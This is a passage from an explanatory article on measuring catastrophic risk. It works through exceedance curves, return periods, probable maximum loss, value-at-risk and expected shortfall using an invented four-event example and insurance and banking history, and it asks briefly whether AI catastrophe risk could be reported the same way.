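# Exceedance Curves, Value-at-Risk and Expected Shortfall for Reporting Catastrophic Risk

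## Why one average says little about rare, very large losses

An exceedance curve graphs the probability that losses over a stated period, usually a year, will exceed each of a range of amounts. Insurers draw these curves for hurricanes and earthquakes, and safety regulators use a version that counts deaths. Banks take single figures from the far end of a loss distribution. Value-at-risk is the loss that only a small stated share of outcomes exceed, and expected shortfall is the average loss over that worst share. The overall average loss is a poor substitute for these measures when most of the damage comes from very rare events, because it describes neither an ordinary year nor a disastrous one.

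### Four events and their average

Risk analysts describe a hazard by its annual frequency, the average number of events in a year, and its severity, the size of the loss from each event. From these they calculate a loss distribution, which gives the probability of each possible total loss in a year. The mean of the distribution, which insurers call the average annual loss, is the average of those totals weighted by probability. The median, or 50% quantile, is the middle value, the smallest total that at least half of all years do not exceed. Similarly, the 95% quantile is the smallest total that at least 95% of years do not exceed.

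An invented example shows the differences. Four events can strike, with losses in billions of dollars. Each strikes at random at a constant average rate, regardless of which events have struck before (a Poisson process), so a year may contain none, one or occasionally several.

| Event | Annual frequency | Loss per event ($ billion) | Contribution to the mean | Share of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
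| A | 0.10 | 1 | 0.1 | 4% |
| B | 0.02 | 10 | 0.2 | 7% |
| C | 0.005 | 100 | 0.5 | 18% |
| D | 0.002 | 1,000 | 2.0 | 71% |
| All | 0.127 | | 2.8 | 100% |

Multiplying each event's frequency by its loss and adding the results gives an average annual loss of 2.8. The probability that none of the four events occurs in a year is e^(−0.127), or 88%, so the median annual loss is zero. The 95% quantile is only 1, the loss from a single event A. The annual loss exceeds the average in fewer than 3 years in 100. It can never equal the average exactly, because every possible total is a whole number.

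D contributes 2.0 of the 2.8 mean, although it occurs only once in 500 years on average. Each event in the table causes ten times the loss of the one above it but is only five, four and then two and a half times as rare, so each contributes more to the mean than the last. A distribution like this has a heavy tail, meaning that the probability of exceeding a loss falls so slowly as the loss grows that rare losses make up much of the mean. Anyone estimating the mean from past losses would probably miss most of it, because a thirty-year record has a 94% chance of containing no D, and without D the expected average is 0.8.

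Real portfolios involve far too many possible events for this kind of arithmetic, so modellers simulate. A program randomly draws the events that strike in an imaginary year, adds up the losses, and repeats this many thousands of times. The share of simulated years with losses above a given amount estimates the probability of exceeding that amount. When tails are heavy, simulation too needs a great many years to estimate the mean precisely. Ten thousand simulated years of the example contain about twenty Ds, give or take four or five, and each extra or missing D changes the simulated mean by 0.1.

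Commercial results have much the same shape. *Broker Overview* (Darr, Kaminski and Waller, 2026) includes an example table from the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter, with an average annual loss of $9 million and a 1% yearly chance of a single event costing $200 million or more. The table also shows a 10% chance of losing more than $5 million in a year, so losses are below the average in at least nine years out of ten.

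### The same mean with no surprises

If the four events were replaced by a bill for exactly 2.8 every year, the mean would be the same. A company would budget for the bill and raise its prices to cover it. It would have no reason to hold spare capital or buy insurance, because it would know the amount in advance.

If the same company faces the four events, 2.8 is a poor guide to how much cash it should keep. In 88 years out of 100 it needs none, but when D strikes it needs 1,000, more than 350 times the annual average. If the company starts every year with 50 of capital, the fixed bill never threatens it, but either C or D would bankrupt it. The chance of at least one of them occurring in thirty years is about 19%. The owners might accept that chance, pay someone else to take on the risk, or leave the business, but they can't decide which to do from the average alone.

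All of this assumes that the frequencies in the table are correct. Even when the frequencies are known, results vary from year to year, which is called outcome variability or aleatory uncertainty. Doubt about the frequencies is model uncertainty, or epistemic uncertainty. The Actuary's *Insights* (2025) illustrates the difference with hurricanes. A forecaster may know that two reach the United States in an average year and still not know how many will come this year, where they will hit, or how strong they will be. Better science and data can reduce doubt about the average, but they reduce uncertainty about a particular season much less.

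The two are easy to confuse when an analyst reports only one number. Suppose experts think D's true frequency is equally likely to be 0.001 or 0.003. The average annual loss is then either 1.8 or 3.8, which again averages to 2.8. A reader who sees only the 2.8 cannot tell that the experts disagree by a factor of three about the event that matters most, or that it might be worth paying for research to find out who is right.

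### Risk as a whole curve

*On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) addresses the complaint about averages by basing its definition of risk on three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. The answer is a list of "triplets", each giving a scenario, its probability and its damage. The analyst sorts the list by damage and adds up the probabilities, starting with the worst scenario, to get the chance of damage at least as bad as each level. A plot of these sums forms a staircase, and a smoothed line through it is the risk curve.

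Kaplan and Garrick objected to the common formula of probability times consequence because it equates a rare disaster with a frequent nuisance. For them the risk was therefore "not the mean of the curve, but the curve itself". In the example above, C contributes 0.5 a year to the mean, as would a loss of 1 every other year, but few people responsible for a budget would regard the two as interchangeable.

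They also thought a single curve was not enough, because nobody knows the frequencies exactly. They wanted a family of curves, each with its own degree of confidence. On the 90% curve, an analyst is 90% confident that damage of a given size or worse happens no more often than the curve indicates. In the example, doubt about D's frequency would separate the curves at the largest losses but not at the small ones.

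They also responded to critics of the Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 American government study of nuclear accidents, who had objected that no list of scenarios is ever complete. They proposed adding a category for everything the analysts had not thought of, with a probability based partly on the fact that nothing in it had happened yet. This is better than leaving the category out, but it probably helps least with the largest losses, because thirty years without a D would be unsurprising whether its frequency was 0.002 or zero.

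The two authors admitted that curves cannot always rank two designs by risk. Where the curves cross, one design is worse for moderate accidents and the other for extreme ones, and neither is simply the riskier. An analyst can force a ranking by assigning a value to each size of damage and taking the average, but they thought this lost a great deal of information. They preferred to show the decision-maker both sets of curves and ask whether the difference was worth the price.

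### From reactors to hurricanes to trading floors

By then, nuclear engineers had been plotting frequency against consequence for some years. At a symposium in 1967, the British engineer F. R. Farmer proposed judging every conceivable reactor accident against a line on a graph that showed the highest acceptable frequency for each amount of radioactive iodine released. Griesmeyer and Okrent, in *On the Development of Quantitative Risk Acceptance Criteria*, a review of such proposals, describe a line so steep that a release ten times larger had to be about 32 times rarer. Under that rule, the biggest accidents add less to the expected harm than the small ones do, which is the reverse of the four-event example. Later British papers used a gentler slope, at which a release ten times larger need only be ten times rarer, so accidents of every size may add equally to the expected harm. Other proposals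 of the 1970s set the limit in terms of the number of deaths.

Insurers developed the idea separately. *Foundation and Development of Natural Catastrophe Modeling* traces computer simulation of natural disasters to the mid-1960s and gives much of the credit to Don G. Friedman, a scientist who worked on floods, windstorms and earthquakes for the Travelers insurance company. Commercial firms followed two decades later. Karen Clark founded Applied Insurance Research (AIR) in 1987, and its competitor RMS began at Stanford University in 1988, according to research cited by *Insurance Journal* (2002). Most insurers kept relying on past claims and rules of thumb. One such rule, according to *The Actuary*, was to double the largest loss in history, which gave about $8 billion after Hurricane Hugo in 1989.

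Hurricane Andrew hit Florida on 24 August 1992 and cost insurers about $15.5 billion. Insurance Journal's *Viewpoint* (2026), by a catastrophe modeller, recounts that AIR warned of insured losses above $13 billion within hours of landfall, while the industry still expected losses in the mid-single-digit billions. The article cites official sources for at least 11 insurer insolvencies and an industry body for at least 16. PropertyCasualty360 (2012) counts eight, excluding subsidiaries that survived only on a parent company's money. It also retells the story of an executive who was pleased with the premiums coming in until his company paid out more than it had made in the previous twenty years. Before the storm, the company's average result over those twenty years would have looked excellent.

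A loss on this scale was imaginable before Hurricane Andrew. Kleindorfer and Kunreuther cite a 1986 industry study of the effect of two $7 billion hurricanes, although no storm had yet cost that much. In November 1992, Clark wrote in *Hurricane Andrew's Message to Insurers* that Andrew was far from the "Big One" and that the damage should have surprised no insurer. Clark had a commercial interest in the alternative, catastrophe models, and a good estimate of the loss from a storm that has already struck is evidence about the damage half of a model, not about how often such storms come. But the estimate still persuaded the market. Reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers, were the first to use the models widely, and primary insurers followed (Business Insurance, *Deadly windstorm Hurricane Andrew*, 2022). By 1997, a new group of Bermuda reinsurers had built their business on the models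 (Fortune, *A new way to bet on disasters*, 1997).

In October 1994, J.P. Morgan published RiskMetrics, its in-house method for measuring the risk of market losses. The release consisted of a fifty-page technical document and free data on how much prices in roughly twenty markets moved and how closely they moved together. It gave banks a common standard and helped make value-at-risk their usual way to express market risk as one figure. MSCI's *Return to RiskMetrics* describes it as the benchmark for measuring financial risk in the years that followed, though that is the judgment of the method's own developers.

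### When the average is the right number

There is a good case for using the mean, which does count D at its full weight. Engineers still often define risk as probability multiplied by consequence, as TU Delft's *Definition of Risk* notes. This product ranks any two options, even when their exceedance curves cross and so don't rank them. Means can also be added, so the expected losses from a dam, a railway and a power station sum to the expected loss from all three, even if one earthquake could destroy them all. A planner can enter the total in a cost-benefit analysis as another yearly cost. Griesmeyer and Okrent describe this use, although they warn that deaths and other harms do not convert easily into money.

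A risk-neutral decision-maker would pay the same amount to avoid a 1% chance of losing 100 as to avoid a certain loss of 1, so the mean is by definition the right number for them. The usual argument for being risk-neutral applies to anyone who faces many independent risks, each small compared with the total, because good and bad luck then largely cancel and the total loss is close to the sum of the means. A large motor insurer is in roughly this position, and so is a government choosing among thousands of minor road repairs.

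In the four-event example, the standard deviation of the yearly loss, the usual measure of spread, is about 45, or sixteen times the mean. If companies, each with its own independent set of four events, shared their losses equally, the standard deviation of each company's share would shrink in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of companies. Reducing it to a tenth of the mean would take about 26,000 companies.

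The risks would also have to be independent, and catastrophes are the standard example of risks that are not. Hurricane Andrew alone produced 790,000 claims, according to PropertyCasualty360 (2007), on policies that had each looked like a small risk among many. The modeller writing in Insurance Journal blames the insolvencies of 1992 on insurers who based their prices on the mean loss while the tail risk grew. Pooling also doesn't help against a loss large enough to exhaust the whole pool.

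A catastrophe caused by artificial intelligence could be a rare, very large loss, and there is no long record of past cases from which to estimate its frequency. Suppose the people who model such catastrophes and the measures meant to prevent them reported their results as insurers, banks and safety regulators do. Would decision-makers learn anything that they could not learn from a single probability or an average?

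## How an exceedance curve is built from simulated events

A catastrophe model produces an exceedance curve by simulating many years. To do so, it needs a list of possible events and a way to calculate what each would cost an insurer.

### From a storm to an insured loss

A modeller starts with an event set, which is a catalogue of simulated hurricanes, earthquakes or floods. Scientists use past events and physical knowledge to estimate where such events happen, how often and how severely, and then generate thousands of possible versions of the coming year. A 10,000-year catalogue contains 10,000 such versions, not a forecast of the next 10,000 years. Verisk, which owns the modelling firm AIR, gives each simulated hurricane a date, a landfall position, a central pressure, a maximum wind speed, a radius and a forward speed. Some of these storms are worse than any on record. Researchers without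 a catalogue can use a public one. *Optimal basis risk weighting in expectile-based parametric insurance* (2026), for example, uses storms from STORM, a data set of 10,000 years of simulated hurricane activity.

The next steps turn each event into money. Lloyd's Market Association's *Catastrophe Modelling Guidance for Non-Catastrophe Modellers* (2013) divides the work among four modules:

- **Exposure.** The user enters the location and insured value of every property, and if possible its construction, age and roof type.
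- **Hazard.** For each event, the program calculates the physical force at each location, such as the wind speed over rough ground or the shaking on soft soil.
- **Vulnerability.** A curve for that type of building converts the force into a damage ratio, the share of the property's value that the event destroys. Engineering studies and past claims supply these curves.
- **Financial terms.** The program applies deductibles, limits and other policy conditions to find what the insurer pays.

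Suppose a storm brings winds of 120 miles an hour to a house insured for $400,000, and the damage ratio for that kind of house at that speed is 15%. The damage is $60,000, and with a $10,000 deductible the insurer pays $50,000. The program repeats this for every insured property in the storm's path and adds up the payments to get the loss from that event, then moves on to the next event.

The curve depends on the policies as much as on the weather, so two insurers using the same event set get different curves. It also depends on data quality. When a user leaves out a building's age or construction, the program typically fills in an estimate, and the Association warns that this doesn't make the results look any less precise.

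*Design and pricing of a transparent parametric-modeled loss CAT bond* (2026) applies the same logic to German windstorms with three components: a model of wind speeds, a function that converts wind speed into damage, and a distribution for the number of storms in a year. The loss for a simulated year is the sum of the losses from each storm at each location it affects. The paper simulates two million years.

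### Tables of events and tables of years

Modellers store the results in one of two forms. An event loss table has one row per event, with its annual rate and its loss. The table of events A to D in the previous section is a small example. Commercial tables usually add a spread around each loss, because the damage is uncertain even when the wind speed is known. *Notes on Using Property Catastrophe Model Results* (Homer and Li, 2017) gives an example of an event with a mean loss of 500, a standard deviation of 1,000 and a maximum of 10,000.

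This spread can change the curve without changing the average annual loss. If event B were equally likely to cost 5 or 15, instead of always costing 10, the average would still be 2.8, but the chance that at least one event in a year costs more than 10 would rise from 0.7% to 1.7%.

A year loss table lists what happened in each simulated year. AIR supplies its results in this form, while RMS has traditionally supplied event loss tables. Homer and Li explain how to simulate a year loss table from an event loss table. For each year, a program draws the number of events from a Poisson distribution whose mean is the sum of all the rates in the event loss table. For each of those events, it picks a row with probability proportional to the row's rate, then draws a loss using that row's mean and spread. In the four-event example, it picks event A with a probability of 79% and event D with a probability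 of under 2%.

To build the curve from the table of years, the program ranks the years from the largest loss to the smallest and divides each rank by the number of years to get the exceedance probability. In 10,000 simulated years, the 40th largest loss has an exceedance probability of 40/10,000, or 0.4%. Insurers call it the 250-year loss, because 1 divided by 0.004 is 250. In Verisk's illustration, which uses an invented portfolio, the 40th largest loss is about $153.6 million, and the 39th and 41st are $156.4 million and $147.4 million. Strictly, the rank counts years with losses equal to a given loss as well as those with larger losses, which matters only when many years have exactly the same loss, as they do with the four events.

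The simulation's estimate of the far tail depends only on those few dozen years at the top, so a different random draw would change the 250-year loss somewhat.

### The largest event and the year's total

A year can contain more than one disaster, so analysts have to decide which loss to rank. The occurrence curve uses the largest event in each year, and the aggregate curve uses the sum of all the year's events. One of Homer and Li's simulated years has two events, with losses of 500 and 300. That year counts as 500 on the occurrence curve and 800 on the aggregate curve. Insurers use the occurrence curve to decide how much reinsurance to buy when the contract covers one event at a time, and the aggregate curve to estimate the total cost of a bad year.

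For Poisson events, nobody needs to simulate the occurrence curve. Let λ be the average number of events per year, and let F(x) be the probability that an event causes a loss of x or less. A share 1 − F(x) of events then exceeds x, so events that large arrive at an average rate of λ(1 − F(x)) a year. Their number in any year also has a Poisson distribution, and the probability of having none is exp(−λ(1 − F(x))). The largest event exceeds x whenever there is at least one such event, so the occurrence curve is:

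O(x) = 1 − exp(−λ(1 − F(x)))

In the four-event example, λ is 0.127. Only C and D cost more than 10, and their rates add up to 0.007. The probability that the largest event costs more than 10 is therefore 1 − exp(−0.007), or 0.70%.

*Exceedance Probability in Catastrophe Modeling* (2021) derives a more general formula. If a year has n independent events, the probability that the largest is no bigger than x is F(x) to the power n. Averaging over n gives the curve for any distribution of event counts. Modellers need this version when storms cluster, because clustering concentrates events in fewer years and so lowers the chance that any particular year has one.

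The assumption about how many events can occur in a year is easy to get wrong. The same paper gives an example with five categories of hurricane and at most one hurricane a year. Under that rule, the chance of any loss is the sum of the annual probabilities, which is 9.0%, but the paper calculates its curve as if the five categories were independent and gets 8.7%.

For the four events, the two curves look like this:

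| Loss ($ billion) | Largest event reaches it | Largest event exceeds it | Year's total exceeds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.9% | 2.66% | 3.12% |
| 10 | 2.66% | 0.70% | 0.90% |
| 100 | 0.70% | 0.20% | 0.26% |
| 1,000 | 0.20% | 0% | 0.02% |

The chance of exceeding 10 is 0.70% for the largest event and 0.90% for the total. The difference comes from years in which neither C nor D occurs but smaller events add up to more than 10. Nearly all of these years have one B and at least one A, which happens in about 0.19% of years. Years with two or more Bs account for the remaining 0.02%.

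Most of this gap arises because B's loss is exactly 10, so a single A in the same year pushes the total above the threshold. At a threshold of 15, the gap nearly disappears, with probabilities of 0.70% for the largest event and 0.72% for the total. In general, the gap can't be larger than the probability of two or more events in a year, which here is 0.74%.

Stephen Jewson, who studies hurricane damage, uses a related measure called the event exceedance frequency. It is the average number of events per year that exceed x, which equals λ(1 − F(x)). Unlike a probability, it can be greater than one. An event that happens once a month on average has a frequency of 12 a year, while the probability of at least one in a year is just under 100%. For the four events, the two measures barely differ. The frequency of losses above 10 is 0.0070 a year, and the probability is 0.00698.

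They differ more for American hurricanes, which cause damage about 1.67 times a year. aggregate's *Catastrophe Modeling*, part of the documentation for a Python package for actuaries, uses Jewson's statistics to calculate all three measures. These are the results for one of its two sets of damage estimates, in billions of dollars:

| Return period (years) | Largest event | Event exceedance frequency | Year's total |
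|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.6 | 6.4 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 37.8 | 39.4 | 46.0 |
| 100 | 141.6 | 141.9 | 160.4 |
| 1,000 | 327.4 | 327.5 | 350.5 |

Hurricanes costing more than $6.4 billion happen once every two years on average. But some years have several, so fewer than half of years have at least one. The loss that a year's largest hurricane has an even chance of exceeding is therefore lower, at $3.6 billion. Jewson recommends using the event frequency to check whether a model produces the right number of storms, and the occurrence curve to check whether it groups them into years correctly.

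At long return periods the first two measures converge because two very large storms rarely strike in the same year. The annual total also gets closer to the largest event in relative terms, from 24% above it at a return period of two years to 7% above it at 1,000 years. This is typical of heavy-tailed losses, where a single event usually causes most of the loss in a very bad year.

### Why the area under the curve is the average

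The aggregate curve contains the average annual loss as well as the tail. Imagine building the curve from 10,000 simulated years, one at a time. A year with a total loss of 100 raises the curve by 1/10,000 at every amount from 0 up to 100, and not at all beyond that. It therefore adds a strip 100 wide and 1/10,000 high. The area of the strip is 100/10,000, which is also what that year contributes to the average. Adding up all the strips gives the whole area on one side and the average annual loss on the other:

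average annual loss = ∫ A(x) dx, from zero to infinity

A(x) is the probability that the year's total loss exceeds x. For the four events, the area under the curve is 2.8. About 1.8 of this lies between losses of 100 and 1,000, where the curve has a height of about 0.2% across a width of 900.

The area under the occurrence curve is the average of each year's largest loss, so it leaves out smaller events in the same year. In the example it is 2.785, which is only trivially different from the aggregate average. The difference would be large for a portfolio exposed to frequent hailstorms, and Verisk recommends the aggregate average as the more robust measure.

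### Return periods and probable maximum loss

The return period of a loss is 1 divided by its annual exceedance probability. If the risk stays constant and years are independent, it is also the average wait between years that exceed the loss. A 100-year loss then has the same 1% chance of being exceeded every year, though many people read the return period as a schedule. The chance of exceeding it at least once in thirty years is 1 minus 0.99 to the power 30, or 26%, and over a century it is 63%.

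A return period applies to a size of loss, not to an event. The Lloyd's Market Association says there is "no such thing as an n-year event", because a rare Category 5 hurricane that skims the coast may cost an insurer less than a more common Category 3 that moves inland. An insurer with no policies in Florida could lose nothing from the state's worst storm in a century.

The loss at a chosen return period is often called the probable maximum loss, or PML. In the four-event example, the 100-year PML is 10, the 250-year PML is 100 and the 1,000-year PML is 1,000. Someone who asks for "the PML" without naming a return period could get any of the three.

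PML also has an older meaning. According to the documentation of aggregate, fire underwriters in the early 1900s used it for the largest loss a building was likely to suffer from one fire if its critical protection systems worked. They called the loss if those systems failed the maximum foreseeable loss. For a large office building, the PML might be four to six floors and the maximum foreseeable loss the entire building. Unlike the catastrophe PML, which is a point on a curve, the fire PML depends on an engineering assumption about sprinklers and fire doors.

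Even catastrophe modellers use the term PML loosely. Homer and Li note that it usually refers to the occurrence curve but sometimes to the aggregate one, and that some people use it for any large loss they have in mind, without a statistical definition. The rating agency AM Best avoids this ambiguity by asking insurers for the 100-year occurrence loss for wind and the 250-year occurrence loss for earthquakes.

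Losses can exceed a PML, however it is defined. The largest loss in a 10,000-year catalogue is only the largest that the program happened to draw. A model that assigns a rate to each event can extend the curve to return periods of more than a million years, but the Association advises putting very little confidence in that part. It treats the total value insured as the worst possible loss.

Companies that use several models also have to combine their curves, and the result depends on the method. Suppose, as in the previous section, that one expert puts the annual frequency of D at 0.001 and another puts it at 0.003. The 400-year loss is 100 according to the first expert and 1,000 according to the second. Averaging the two amounts gives 550, a loss that none of the four events could cause. Averaging the probabilities gives D a 0.2% chance, which is below the 0.25% threshold for a 400-year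 loss, so the combined figure is 100. Homer and Li report that companies commonly average the amounts, although only averaging the probabilities corresponds to a definite set of simulated events.

### Why the axes are often logarithmic

On linear axes, a curve for the four events would be nearly useless. Nine-tenths of its width would lie between 100 and 1,000, where the curve is at about a sixtieth of its starting height. A reader would see a steep drop at the left edge and then a line barely above zero, although the area under that line represents most of the average loss.

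Logarithmic axes give equal space to equal multiples. The distance from 1 to 10 is the same as from 100 to 1,000, and the distance from 10% to 1% is the same as from 1% to 0.1%. All four events are then visible, and the slope shows how quickly the probability falls as the loss grows. From A to B to C to D, each tenfold increase in the loss reduces the probability of reaching it by a factor of about 4.5, then 3.8, then 3.5, so the points lie close to a straight line. On these axes, a heavy tail appears as a gentle slope like this one.

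On a log plot, the area under the curve no longer equals the average annual loss. The stretch from 100 to 1,000 takes up a third of the width between 1 and 1,000, so it looks no more important than the stretch from 1 to 10, even though it contributes far more to the mean. The plot therefore works best with the average annual loss printed beside it.

### The world's insured losses in 2026

Verisk's *2026 Global Modeled Catastrophe Losses Report* (2026) contains points from an aggregate curve for insured property in more than 120 countries and regions. The average annual loss is $171 billion. The industry has a 5% chance of losing more than $309 billion in a year, a 1% chance of losing more than $477 billion and a 0.4% chance of losing more than $606 billion. The regional figures, in billions of dollars, show what happens when someone tries to add such points together:

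| Region | Average annual loss | 1% (100-year) loss | 0.4% (250-year) loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 124 | 433 | 565 |
| Europe | 24 | 101 | 128 |
| Asia | 10 | 58 | 79 |
| Latin America | 7 | 67 | 100 |
| Oceania | 5 | 35 | 46 |
| Sum of the regions | 170 | 694 | 918 |
| World, according to Verisk | 171 | 477 | 606 |

The regional averages add up to the world average, apart from rounding. The regional 1% losses add up to $217 billion more than the world figure, because the worst years for North America are rarely the worst years for Europe or Asia. To combine regions correctly, an analyst adds their losses within each simulated year and then ranks the totals. This requires the year loss tables, because the published curve points don't show which losses occurred in the same year.

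The world curve is much flatter than the one in the four-event example, with a 250-year loss 3.5 times the average rather than 36 times. Severe thunderstorms, which strike often and in many places, account for 40% of the world's average insured loss, against 27% for tropical cyclones and 10% for earthquakes. Even so, Verisk (2026) cautions in the press release for the report that the $171 billion is not a prediction for any single year.

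The figures also change from year to year for reasons other than the weather. In 2021 Verisk's average was $87 billion and its 1% loss was $285 billion. The average has since nearly doubled. The value of insured property grew by about 7% a year, or roughly 40% over five years, so more than half of the increase must have other causes. Verisk's explanations include new models for regions and hazards that it previously left out, better data and revised views of the risk. It also updated its estimates of demand surge, the rise in the price of labour and materials after a disaster, which now contributes $15.7 billion to the average.

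The figures still omit some losses. The kinds of events that Verisk models caused 94% of the world's insured catastrophe losses from 2016 to 2025, and the company acknowledges that including the rest would raise the figures slightly.

### Lloyd's and its named disasters

An insurer can also describe a large loss without a curve. Lloyd's of London is a market in which separate groups of investors, called syndicates, sell insurance. Each syndicate estimates its own losses from a set of specified events, called *Realistic Disaster Scenarios (RDS)*. The compulsory scenarios include two consecutive windstorms on the Atlantic seaboard, a Californian earthquake, a flood in the United Kingdom, terrorism and cyber attacks. Each syndicate adds two scenarios of its own for important risks that the compulsory list misses. It also reports on more specialised scenarios, such as a collision between aircraft,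 if the loss would pass a threshold.

A scenario loss is the amount a specified event would cost an insurer, and estimating it doesn't require knowing how often the event happens. In the four-event example, the loss from D is 1,000 whether its frequency is 0.001, 0.003 or unknown. This makes scenarios useful for terrorism and cyber attacks, where the past is a poor guide to frequency. Scenario losses can also be added across syndicates, because every syndicate estimates its loss from the same event. Lloyd's monitors the total for the compulsory scenarios.

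A list of scenarios can't show how likely a syndicate is to fail, or whether an unlisted event would be worse. Two syndicates with identical scenario losses may face very different risks if one has concentrated its policies just outside the path of the specified storm.

Lloyd's guidance, *2027 Capital & Planning Catastrophe Risk* (2026), therefore requires both scenario losses and the 1-in-30 aggregate loss for the whole world, for American windstorms and for earthquakes in the United States and Canada. Syndicates must also report their mean and 1-in-200 catastrophe losses and file the event or year tables behind their forecasts for natural catastrophes. For most of the scenarios, a syndicate with its own capital model must keep its loss before reinsurance to at most 80% of its required capital plus expected profit, and its loss after reinsurance to at most 30%.

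A separate limit on the tail of the curve applies to a syndicate that models its own insurance claims. Its 1-in-500 loss after reinsurance may not exceed 135% of its 1-in-200 loss. A company facing the four events without reinsurance would fail this test, because its 1-in-200 annual loss is 100 and its 1-in-500 loss is 200, from a year with two C events. Event D does not affect the result, because its probability in any year is 0.1998%, just under the 0.2% cut-off. The result would be the same if D cost a thousand times as much.

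## Value-at-risk and expected shortfall

Value-at-risk (VaR) is the loss at one point on an exceedance curve. The analyst chooses the point by setting a confidence level α, the share of outcomes that must lie at or below that loss. The 1-in-200 and 1-in-500 losses that Lloyd's compares are the 99.5% and 99.8% VaR of a syndicate's annual losses, and a 100-year PML is an insurer's term for a 99% VaR. Expected shortfall (ES) is the average loss over the worst 1 − α share of outcomes, so it also depends on the size of the losses beyond the VaR.

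### Reading both figures off the curve

For a loss L, the formal definition of VaR is:

VaR_α = min { x : P(L ≤ x) ≥ α }

Value-at-risk at level α is the smallest amount for which the chance of a larger loss is no more than 1 − α. On an exceedance curve, it is the smallest loss at which the curve is on or below a horizontal line at height 1 − α.

In the four-event example, the curve for the largest event of the year drops from 2.66% to 0.70% at a loss of 10. The line for 99% confidence, at a height of 1%, crosses the curve at this drop, so the 99% VaR is 10. The same method gives 100 at 99.5% and 1,000 at 99.9%.

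ES is the average of the VaRs at every level from α up to 100%:

ES_α = (1 / (1 − α)) ∫ VaR_u du, for u from α to 1

At 99% this means averaging over the worst 1% of years. D is the largest event in about 0.20% of years and C in about 0.50%, and the remaining 0.30% are years in which B is the largest. D therefore makes up 20% of the tail, C 50% and B 30%, and the weighted average of 1,000, 100 and 10 is about 253.

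ES can also be calculated by dividing the area under the exceedance curve to the right of the VaR by 1 − α, then adding the VaR. In the example, the area beyond 10 is 2.426. Dividing by 0.01 gives 242.6, and adding 10 gives 252.6, the same answer before rounding. At a confidence level of zero, the "worst share" is all outcomes, so ES is the ordinary mean.

| Confidence level | VaR ($ billion) | ES ($ billion) |
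|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1 | 54 |
| 97.5% | 10 | 107 |
| 99% | 10 | 253 |
| 99.5% | 100 | 460 |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The choice of curve hardly matters here. Using the year's total loss leaves the VaRs at 99% and 99.5% unchanged and gives an ES of about 254 at 99% and about 461 at 99.5%.

VaR depends heavily on the choice of level. Between 99% and 99.9% it rises a hundredfold, while ES rises fourfold. VaR also jumps abruptly, from 100 at a level of 99.80% to 1,000 at 99.81%, while ES moves only from 999 to 1,000. A small revision to the model can cause the same jump. Raising D's annual frequency from 0.0020 to 0.0021 would increase the 99.8% VaR from 100 to 1,000.

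VaR also does not depend on the size of any loss beyond it. If D caused a loss of 10,000 instead of 1,000, the 99% and 99.5% VaRs would still be 10 and 100, but the 99% ES would rise from 253 to about 2,050. Acerbi, Nordio and Sirtori (2001), in *Expected Shortfall as a Tool for Financial Risk Management*, recommended ES for situations like this, in which two portfolios have the same VaR but different risks. *Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management* (2017) describes VaR as the minimum loss in the worst cases and ES as the expected loss in them. It is therefore a mistake to read a 99% VaR as the worst case, because it is the smallest loss in the worst 1% of cases.

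This gives people who work under a VaR limit a way around it. Suppose a trader with a 99.5% limit sells insurance against D. The buyer pays a premium every year, and D has less than a 0.5% chance of happening, so the contract on its own adds income and no measured risk. ES at the same level would include the possible payout.

But this sensitivity makes ES depend heavily on the frequency of D, which the experts cannot agree on. D accounts for 79% of the 99% ES. With a frequency of 0.001 the ES is 154, and with 0.003 it is 351. The 99% VaR is 10 in both cases. VaR is steadier because it leaves out the disputed part of the model, which is an advantage for setting a trading limit but a serious defect for learning about catastrophes. For the heaviest tails the mean is infinite, and so is ES.

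### When losses come in lumps

The common description of ES as the mean loss given that VaR is exceeded is correct when the loss distribution is continuous, meaning that any exact amount has zero probability. It can be wrong when some exact amounts have positive probability, as with loans that either default or don't, insurance policies that pay a fixed sum, and the four events.

The 99% VaR in the example is 10. The largest event's loss exceeds 10 in only 0.70% of years and equals 10 in another 1.97%. The worst 1% of years must therefore include some, but not all, of the years in which the loss is exactly 10. The loose definition "more than VaR" excludes all of those years, and "VaR or more" includes all of them.

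| Confidence level | VaR | Mean of losses above VaR | Mean of losses at or above VaR | ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 10 | 358 | 101 | 253 |
| 99.5% | 100 | 1,000 | 358 | 460 |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | undefined | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Acerbi and Tasche (2002), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, compared the competing definitions and showed which one survives lumps. Their formula starts with all losses at or above VaR and then takes away the surplus part of the lump. Written for losses and a confidence level α, it is:

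ES_α = [ E(L; L ≥ VaR_α) − VaR_α × (P(L ≥ VaR_α) − (1 − α)) ] / (1 − α)

The first term is the part of the mean that comes from losses of VaR or more, which is 2.692 in the example at 99%. Losses that large have a probability of 2.664%, which is 1.664 percentage points more than the 1% tail. Multiplying this excess by the VaR of 10 gives 0.166. Subtracting that from 2.692 leaves 2.526, and dividing by 0.01 gives an expected shortfall of 253.

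Acerbi and Tasche also proved that ES changes continuously with the confidence level for any distribution, whereas the loose versions can jump. In the example, the mean of losses at or above VaR jumps from 101 at a level of 99.30% to 358 at 99.31%, while ES rises from 357 to 361. An analyst reporting that mean instead of ES could more than triple the figure by raising the level 0.01 percentage points.

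Acerbi and Tasche also proved a third result, that the natural estimate of ES from a simulation converges to the true value as the number of simulated years grows. With 10,000 years, this estimate of the 99% ES is the average loss in the 100 worst years. The corresponding estimate of VaR, the loss in the 100th worst year, may never converge. Suppose a risk has exactly a 1% chance each year of a loss of 100, and otherwise no loss. The estimated 99% VaR is 100 if slightly more than 1% of simulated years have a loss and zero if slightly fewer do, and it keeps switching between the two as the simulation gets longer. The estimated ES converges to 100.

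ES is also called conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), average value-at-risk, tail value-at-risk (TVaR) and mean shortfall. Some writers use one or other of these names for the loose versions, so the "99% CVaR" of a lumpy risk may be a different quantity in different reports. Notation also varies. Acerbi and Tasche treat losses as negative profits and use α for the share of outcomes in the tail, so their 1% level is the 99% level here.

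### A reserve and a penalty

Rockafellar and Uryasev, in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*, developed a method that finds VaR and ES together. It turns the calculation into a search for the cheapest reserve:

ES_α = min over s of [ s + E(max(L − s, 0)) / (1 − α) ]

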